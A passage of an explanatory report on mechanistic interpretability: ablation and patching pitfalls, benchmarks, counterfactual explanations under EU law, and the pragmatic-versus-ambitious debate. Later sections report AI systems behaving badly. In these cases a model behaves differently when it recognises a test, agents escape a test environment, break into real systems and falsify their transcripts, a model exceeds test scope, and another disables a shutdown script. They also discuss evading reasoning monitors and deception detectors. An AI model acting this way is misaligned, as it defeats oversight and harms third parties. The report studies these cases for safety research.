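All three circuits are perfectly faithful, but only the second passes every test. Circuits found in real models rarely pass them all. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit usually explains 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour. They use "completeness" for the share of a behaviour that a circuit accounts for, which is closer to what this report calls faithfulness, so it is worth checking each study's definitions.

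None of these tests checks the description a researcher gives a head. Suppose we say that head A responds to "coffee", when it actually responds to "cream". If every prompt in our test set contains both words, we won't notice the mistake. A new prompt such as "I like my potatoes with cream and" would reveal it, because head A would still raise the probability of "sugar".

Causal scrubbing, a method from 2022, checks for such mistakes systematically. It replaces an activation with one from another input that should be equivalent if the explanation is right. If A responds to "coffee", replacing its activation with the one from "I like my coffee with milk and" should leave the lead unchanged. If the lead drops, the description of A is wrong.

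### How ablation can mislead

Switching a head off means replacing its output with something else, and the result depends on the replacement. Suppose a head adds 3 to the lead of "sugar" on the coffee prompt, 2 on average over many prompts about food, and −3 on "I like my eggs with salt and". On the coffee prompt, replacing the head's output with zero lowers the lead by 3, using the average lowers it by 1, and using the output from the egg prompt lowers it by 6. All three numbers are correct, because each compares the head's output with a different alternative.

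The choice also affects which circuit a researcher finds. Mueller and colleagues scored circuits of many sizes by their distance from a faithfulness of 1, so 0 is the best score. On GPT-2's Mary and John task, one method scored 0.03 when it searched with activations from a contrasting prompt and 0.29 when it searched with average activations. This gap is partly due to the final evaluation, which used contrasting prompts for all circuits. The gap was much smaller in Llama 3.1 8B, where the scores were 0.01 and 0.04. The contrasting prompt also determines what the circuit explains. If it replaces a name with a random one, the circuit explains why the model prefers the right name to a random name, not why it prefers Mary to John.

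Backup components cause another error by making important components look unnecessary. Switching off head A in the invented model leaves the lead at 3, because B takes over. On the scale that Barez and colleagues propose, A has a sufficiency of 3/3 = 1 and a necessity of 1 − 3/3 = 0, although A produces the whole lead in a normal run. GPT-2's name movers would also get a low necessity score, because backup heads take over from them. Kadem and Zheng point out that when two components do the same job, each looks unimportant if removed alone, but removing both does great damage. Researchers can test components in combination, but even the smallest GPT-2 has 10,296 pairs of heads to test.

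### Patching a path the model doesn't use

A probe may find information that later layers ignore. Researchers use patching to address this problem because it shows an effect on the output. But when they patch a single direction instead of a whole component, they can create an effect that has little to do with how the model normally works.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a tiny network that returns its input x unchanged:

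h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

Only h₃ carries x to the output. A probe could read x perfectly from h₁, but h₁ doesn't affect the output. Changing h₂ would affect the output, but h₂ is always 0, so that path is dormant.

Running the network on 1 gives h = (1, 0, 1), and running it on 5 gives (5, 0, 5). Patching the direction (1, 1, 0) from the second run into the first changes only the sum of h₁ and h₂. The patch raises this sum from 1 to 5 by adding 2 to each, which gives h = (3, 2, 1) and an output of 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The output changes because the patch uses a difference in h₁, which has no effect on the output, to activate h₂, which is otherwise always 0. The result could therefore mislead us into thinking that the network stores x in this direction.

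The same thing happens in GPT-2. Its circuit for the Mary and John sentence depends on which name comes first. Makelov and colleagues looked for this information in a feed-forward layer that contributes little to the circuit. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction until patching it has the desired effect. They then patched between sentences that differ only in the order of the names:

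| What they patched | Reduction in the preference for the right name |
|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward layer | −8% |
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% |
| Only the part of it that can't affect the layer's output | 0% |
| Only the remaining part | 13.5% |

The layer has 3,072 neurons but an output of 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its activation space can't affect the output. The part of the direction that lies in those dimensions distinguishes the two name orders better than the rest does. A probe would therefore find the order of the names in dimensions that the model provably can't use.

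As a check, the researchers applied the same method to the residual stream just after this layer. Patching the direction they found there reduced the preference by 141%, so the model on average preferred the wrong name. After they removed the part of the direction the name movers can't read, patching it still reduced the preference by 128%. The residual stream is a safer place to look because everything earlier layers computed at a position has to pass through it.

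Dormant paths may also explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers where tracing had shown little effect. Makelov and colleagues showed that such an edit in GPT-2 XL has nearly the same effect as changing one direction in the neurons' activations. When they removed the part of that direction that can't affect the layer's output, the edits had almost no effect.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed DAS, objected to the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argue that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition, and that the cases found in practice result from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The tiny network gives them some support because, as Makelov and colleagues acknowledge, its hidden layer could be rotated so that the "illusory"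 direction becomes the one that carries x. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix the neurons of one layer with the residual stream, which is much harder to justify. Whichever side is right, patching the whole layer and removing the part that can't matter are quick checks.

### Testing a whole algorithm

Some researchers start with an algorithm and test whether the network carries it out. Causal abstraction, the theory behind this approach, requires that changing a step in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network.

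Mueller and colleagues illustrate the test with the school method of addition. In 17 + 25, the ones add up to 12, so the algorithm carries a 1 and gets 42. In 30 + 47, it carries nothing. If we run the algorithm on 17 + 25 but take the carry from 30 + 47, it returns 32. We then run the network on 17 + 25 and replace the features that supposedly represent the carry with their values from 30 + 47. If the network also returns 32, its output matches the algorithm's. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the outputs match.

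The features may be single neurons, directions or something more complicated, but allowing any kind of feature causes a problem. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the map between network and algorithm can be arbitrarily complicated, any network matches any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. One assumption is that different inputs produce different activations, so a complicated enough map can identify the input from its activations and carry out the algorithm itself.

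They confirmed this on language models with random weights. Such a model can't complete the Mary and John sentence, but their maps matched it to an algorithm for the task with 100% accuracy. They also succeeded with the smallest trained Pythia models, which can't do the task either. Simpler maps were enough as training progressed, so the complexity of the map does provide some information about the network. But nobody has a principled rule for how much complexity to allow. Linear maps avoid this problem, but they require assuming that the network represents the relevant information linearly.

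A randomly initialised network is a useful control for other methods too. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues found that some popular saliency methods for images gave similar results for trained and untrained networks. Makelov and colleagues replaced the weights of a feed-forward layer with random numbers and still found a direction with a strong effect.

Sparse autoencoders can also find readable features in networks with random weights. Such a network still turns different tokens into different vectors, so an autoencoder may find a direction that responds to "coffee". "Responds to coffee" would be a correct description of that direction, but the feature comes from the text, and the network has learned nothing about coffee. Readability alone is therefore weak evidence of what a model has learned, and researchers should compare a trained network's features with those of a random one.

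### Several explanations for the same network

Even if an explanation passes every test, a different one may pass them too. For example, XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. A network could compute it by checking that "A or B" is true and "A and B" is false, or by checking that either "A without B" or "B without A" is true. The outputs are always the same, but if both inputs are true, "A or B" and "A and B" are both true, while "A without B" and "B without A" are both false.

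In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each, which made it small enough to search exhaustively. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each circuit's neurons could be interpreted as logic gates in 535.8 ways on average, which gives about 45,500 explanations in total. They also started from two algorithms and looked for places in the network that matched them. Both algorithms fit perfectly, in 159 ways altogether.

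Larger networks had more explanations. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had just one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but going beyond about four gates didn't reduce it further. In a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the small final layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

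These numbers somewhat overstate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in different neurons as two explanations, and they accept any circuit that can compute XOR by itself, whether or not the full network relies on it. A completeness test would probably eliminate many of these circuits. The networks are also tiny and have little in common with a Transformer trained on text. But the researchers are right that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should show why.

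One reply is that explanations don't have to be unique. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make identical predictions. If an explanation lets us predict and control a model, that may be enough. This standard is reasonable for correcting a model's behaviour, but less so for finding out whether the model reached its answer honestly, because two explanations that meet it could disagree about that.

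Preferring the simplest explanation didn't narrow the choice to one in these experiments. Méloux and colleagues see more promise in applying causal abstraction strictly, which requires an explanation to also account for the parts of the network it leaves out. Sutter and colleagues' result means that this would work only with an assumption about how networks represent information.

### When are two explanations the same?

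Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ask the easier question of whether two models work in the same way, without first having to describe how either works. They define two interpretations as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other.

To test this, they make variants of each model by changing parts that don't matter for the task. They then compare the models' activations, using a measure of how well a linear map can turn one model's activations into another's. If two models work differently, each should resemble its own variants more than it resembles the other model. If p is the share of comparisons in which this happens, the score is

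congruity = 1 − |2p − 1|

It is 0 if a model is always closer to its own variants, and 1 if the model is closer to them half the time, as would happen by chance.

Sun and Toneva first used Transformers whose algorithms they knew because they had written them by hand. The models had to decide whether a list contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four algorithms sorted the list and two counted its entries. Models with the same algorithm had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms.

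On the Mary and John task, congruity was high within the GPT-2 and Pythia families (0.73 and 0.92) and averaged 0.13 between them. This agrees with earlier studies in which the two families used different circuits. If a model with 2.8 billion parameters works like one with 160 million, researchers could study the smaller one instead. However, models in a family share training data and much of their design, which could make their activations similar even if they work differently. The method also requires knowing which components don't matter, so it depends on somebody having found the circuit correctly.

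### A common benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), by Mueller and colleagues, lets researchers compare methods on the same models and tasks. The models range from the smallest GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 8B. The tasks include the Mary and John sentence, arithmetic, and multiple-choice questions about colours and school science.

In one part, methods have to find circuits. The table shows the average distance from perfect faithfulness on the Mary and John task, where lower is better:

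| Method | GPT-2 | Qwen 2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Random connections | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Comparing vectors, without intervention | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Patching every connection separately | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Estimating all effects from derivatives | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Averaging derivatives over several steps | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The last method, a form of attribution patching, did best on average across tasks. It is also much faster than patching each connection, which did surprisingly badly on Qwen. One reason may be that patching each connection is so slow that the researchers could run it on only a few examples. Another is that it tests connections one at a time, so it can miss how they work together.

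The other part of the benchmark tests how well methods find the features that represent a given variable, such as the continent of a city. DAS did best, as expected, since it trains on the measure that the benchmark uses. Features from sparse autoencoders were no better than the plain coordinates of the vector. For continents in Llama, the average accuracy was 75% for DAS, 68% for plain coordinates and 64% for autoencoder features. This fits the DeepMind team's disappointing results when using autoencoder features as detectors.

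Outside teams have since improved on these results. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report that it helped to combine several methods for finding circuits, and to discard connections whose effect was helpful in some samples and harmful in others. The ranking of methods depended on the measure, so none won overall. A version of DAS with a non-linear step in training raised accuracy for continents in Llama from 75% to 83%. Arad and colleagues warn that such flexible methods may find variables the model doesn't contain, the problem Sutter and colleagues identified.

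Low scores on the benchmark are hard to interpret for the same reason. No method reliably found the carry in addition. The methods may be too weak, or the models may add without carrying, as Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to do.

Nobody knows the true circuit in an ordinary model, so MIB can only measure whether a circuit behaves like the model. Mueller and colleagues therefore added a model trained to contain a known circuit. For this model, the score is the probability that a method ranks a connection from the true circuit above one from outside it. The best method scored 0.81, random rankings scored 0.44, and patching each connection scored only 0.28, although it had done best on GPT-2. A method that does well at matching a model's behavior can evidently still fail to find the right parts. The benchmark also doesn't test whether a researcher's description of a component is right or useful.

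### Five dimensions

Barez and colleagues propose a broader standard, with five dimensions on which researchers should report their results:

| Dimension | What it tests | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Whether importance scores match the real effects of interventions | Correlation between the two |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour the explanation covers | Share of prompts on which the identified parts matter |
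| Stability | Whether the result survives changes that shouldn't affect it | Agreement between random seeds or rewordings |
| Causal validity | Whether the parts are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour | Effect on this behaviour as a share of the effects on all behaviours tested |
| Human interpretability | Whether people can use the explanation | Gain in how well people predict the model's answers |

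Barez and colleagues also ask for comparisons with simple alternatives, such as an equal number of random components, and for reports of failures, since studies often present the examples that worked best. The framework sets no minimum score, and they acknowledge that thresholds would be somewhat arbitrary and that testing all five dimensions may require too many resources for large models. Human interpretability is the hardest to measure because it requires experiments with people, and an explanation that is clear to an interpretability researcher may mean nothing to a doctor.

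## Does it give people the explanations they want from AI?

People ask for explanations of AI systems because they have decisions to make, and the decisions differ:

| Who asks | What they have to decide |
|---|---|
| A rejected loan applicant | Whether to contest the decision, and what to change before applying again |
| A doctor using a diagnostic tool | Whether to trust its suggestion for this patient |
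| A regulator | Whether the system treats people lawfully across many cases |
| A developer | What caused a fault, and how to fix it |
| A researcher | Which theory of the model is right |

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) distinguishes explanations for non-specialists from explanations for theorists, who run experiments, combine the results and refine their theories. Most methods in the earlier sections serve theorists and, to some extent, developers.

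*Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) describes a family doctor who enters a patient's symptoms into an AI system. A circuit of 26 attention heads would not help the doctor during an appointment. The system could write out its reasons, but according to the agenda, a model's written reasoning is not a reliable guide to what happens inside it. The doctor needs a faithful explanation in plain language, and few existing methods provide one.

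### The refused loan

Suppose a bank scores loan applications with the following formula, in thousands of euros, and approves those that score 40 or more:

score = 2 × income − 4 × debt − 12 if the applicant lives in certain districts

An applicant from one of these districts with an income of 30 and debts of 5 scores 60 − 20 − 12 = 28, so the bank refuses the loan. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed the decision. Here the bank could say it would have approved the loan if the applicant's debts had been €3,000 lower, or their income €6,000 higher. The applicant can check the figures for mistakes and knows what to aim for next time.

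If the bank used a language model instead of a formula, a circuit might show which heads carried the debt figure to the last position and which neurons responded to it. The applicant couldn't do much with that information. The bank can find a counterfactual by changing the application and running the model again, without knowing how the model works inside.

European law seems to require something closer to a counterfactual explanation. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision about them on the output of a high-risk system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act lists assessing individuals' creditworthiness as a high-risk use. A bank that based a lending decision on such a system would have to explain clearly the system's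 role and the main elements of the decision, but the article doesn't mention the model's internal workings. Under the Act as passed in 2024, the right starts on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, including those that define which systems count as high-risk, which would also affect when loan applicants can use this right.

The EU's older data protection law already entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of fully automated decisions of this kind. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of a customer in Austria who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would explain the decision clearly enough. It suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how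 much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. A circuit is much closer to the formula or the step-by-step description that the court rejected.

But the bank chooses which counterfactuals to give. Our applicant would also have got the loan with an address in another district, since 60 − 20 = 40, and the bank has good reasons not to mention this. A regulator can discover it by changing the address on many applications, but only if it thinks to test the address. Testing is harder when a language model infers something the form doesn't ask for, such as the applicant's gender from the wording of a letter, because there is no entry to change. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found that their method could reveal a model's inferences about a user's gender or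 occupation from its activations. Finding such an inference wouldn't prove that it affected the loan, but the regulator would then know what to test.

### What a model's behaviour can hide

Developers have a stronger reason to look inside a model, because its outputs can mislead them about how it behaves elsewhere. For example, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that when Anthropic audited Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action when it recognised one.

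Anthropic's interpretability researchers then used steering, which changes a model's activations while it runs:

new activation = activation − α × v

Here v is a direction that represents the model's awareness of being tested, and α sets the strength of the change. Researchers often find such a direction by taking the average activation on texts with some property and subtracting the average on texts without it. With this direction subtracted, Sonnet 4.5 showed misaligned behaviour about 8% of the time.

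The true rate could be higher or lower than 8%, because the steering only partly suppressed the model's awareness of being tested and may have disturbed other things. The researchers could also have tried to write more realistic tests, though a model good at spotting tests might have spotted those too. Still, the intervention showed that the original 0% was not evidence of good behaviour in general. Barez and colleagues point out that it didn't fully explain how the model recognises a test. The result therefore supports using a model's internals, but gives little support to reverse engineering.

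Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 using a tool that describes the model's activations in words. To build it, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train two copies of the model together. The first turns an activation into text, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from that text alone. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is close to the original. The descriptions revealed cases in which Claude believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

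The descriptions are in plain language, as the doctor wanted, but their faithfulness is less certain. The training doesn't explicitly reward true descriptions, so the researchers checked the audit findings with independent methods. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critical forum post, argues that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given phrase, and that the describing model may invent the thoughts an auditor is looking for.

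Investigators don't always have access to a model's internals. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes the outside investigation by Redwood Research and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI but could not run the main model. They worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. The agents had researched how to falsify these transcripts. METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of those it evaluated and couldn't rule out that it had missed more skilful ones. Its 91-page report doesn't contain the words "activation" or "interpretability".

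The case also supports a much simpler method than interpretability. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but it wasn't running at the time. Such monitoring might have prevented the incident, even if it couldn't fully explain it afterwards.

Anthropic also relied on text to find its own incidents. For *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. It found four incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The people running the tests had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. How worrying its behaviour was depends heavily on whether it still believed this when it attacked a real company, and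 a transcript may not show this. Lindsey says that such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and that the interpretability team has put significant effort into them. The team also worked on the case in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), where Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of a test in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

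A model's written reasoning may become less useful for explaining its answers. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

### Does safety require understanding the whole system?

In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) argue that mechanistic interpretability can give people the explanations they want from AI. They criticise much of explainable AI for a "divide-and-conquer" strategy, in which each method explains some aspect of a system in some context. A saliency map for one decision and a counterfactual for another don't explain how the trained system works as a whole, which society needs to understand to judge whether the system is safe. They therefore recommend the coordinated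 strategies biologists use to discover how the parts of an organism work together.

One objection is that mechanistic interpretability also divides and conquers. A circuit covers one task and an attribution graph covers one prompt, and researchers have not found a way to assemble thousands of these results into an account of the whole model. Kästner and Crook could answer that biology began with isolated findings too, and that they are recommending a direction for the field rather than praising its current state.

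The Sonnet 4.5 audit suggests a more serious objection. It uncovered a safety problem using a single direction in activation space, without a functional account of the whole model. Similarly, doctors used anaesthetics safely for a long time before anyone understood how they worked. The argument for needing a full account is more convincing when the goal is to show that a model has no hidden dangerous behaviour, because a partial explanation can't rule out a problem in the part it leaves out.

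### Pragmatic and ambitious aims

Researchers disagree about whether to pursue that stronger kind of assurance. Google DeepMind's team announced in December 2025 that it had moved from reverse engineering to what Nanda and colleagues call pragmatic interpretability. The team chooses a problem that matters for the safety of future AI, finds a "proxy task" that measures progress on it with today's models, and tries the simplest methods first, including ones that don't involve looking inside the model.

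They gave two main reasons for the change. Near-complete reverse engineering still seemed far out of reach, while partial understanding had already been useful. They also thought researchers could easily fool themselves without an objective test. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and measured progress largely by how well a given number of features could reconstruct an activation. In hindsight, they couldn't say what a better score meant for their goals. They learned much more from practical tasks, such as the test on harmful prompts described earlier. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) also supports the change by citing the Sonnet 4.5 audit, in which autoencoders did not beat simple steering either.

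In another of their examples, the researchers explained a model's behavior without examining its internals. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of mathematics problems and told it that the computer would shut down before it could finish them. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused by conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to accept the shutdown, although its behavior had looked like self-preservation. When they added that the shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied.

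Changing the prompt gives stronger evidence here than the model's written reasoning, which can be unfaithful. The result makes a drive for self-preservation an unlikely explanation in this setting, and getting it takes a tiny fraction of the effort of tracing a circuit. The same result would be less reassuring from a model that recognises tests and behaves well in them.

A year later, Anthropic's team announced that it was changing direction too, mostly for the practical reasons above, but also because it wanted to predict the effects of training.

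Gao, who worked on OpenAI's weight-sparse models, defends the original goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025). Gao compares testing a model's behaviour to looking for a software bug by printing a few values at a time. A debugger shows the program's whole state, so it can reveal at once that several of the programmer's assumptions were wrong. Seeing inside the model matters most when two hypotheses predict the same behaviour, such as that a model is honest or only pretending to be. Gao also argues that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working, which is important if future AI differs greatly from today's.

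Gao's evidence is that circuits have become much simpler. The 26 heads in the Mary and John circuit have 64 channels each, or 1,664 in total. In the weight-sparse models, about half a dozen channels and neurons can explain a behaviour of roughly similar complexity. The test was also slightly stricter, because Gao and colleagues replaced everything outside the circuit with averages over the whole training text. The 2022 study used averages over similar sentences, which still contain whatever those sentences have in common.

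Gao acknowledges that the comparison is uneven, because OpenAI trained new models to be easy to interpret, while the 2022 study explained an existing one. Neurons picked at random from the sparse models are also much harder to interpret than those in the selected circuits. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures anyone has proposed. Gao therefore proposes working towards stricter measures step by step, with a fully interpretable model the size of GPT-1 as a possible milestone, but admits that full understanding may be impossible. The goal may be closer than Gao assumes if Cammarata is right that most neurons are already readable, but that claim is still disputed.

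A commenter on Gao's post doubts that the goal makes sense. A large model contains far more detail than a person can hold in mind. Answering even one question with certainty would require showing that no hidden structure in the model invalidates the answer, and backup heads make this difficult in practice. If researchers settle for answers that are more reliable but still uncertain, the commenter sees little difference between their approach and the pragmatic one.

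Another commenter thinks the difference between detecting deception and understanding its cause matters once developers act on a finding. If they train a model until a detector stops reporting deception, the model may learn to deceive in a way that the detector misses. Developers who understand the cause might be able to remove it instead. This is a reasonable hope, but so far there is little evidence for it in large models.

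The two sides also disagree about how to choose research projects. One critic of the DeepMind post argues that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's theories, so demanding a practical purpose would have discouraged both. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* gives more modest examples from AI, such as the discovery of induction heads, which led to better designs for state space models, an alternative to the Transformer. Nanda and colleagues accept that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but think too many already do. They advise checking after about two weeks whether an idea shows signs of working.

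*The pragmatic interpretability trap* makes nearly the opposite complaint. It argues that interpretability methods take a lot of resources, and if researchers always compare them with less demanding alternatives on a practical task, only the work that scores well will continue, whether or not it improves anyone's understanding.

But a practical task can also test understanding. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and teams that didn't know the goal tried to discover it with different techniques. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a similar automated test, in which AI agents had to find out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. Agents that could read descriptions of the model's activations did better than the baselines, and could succeed even without access to its training data.
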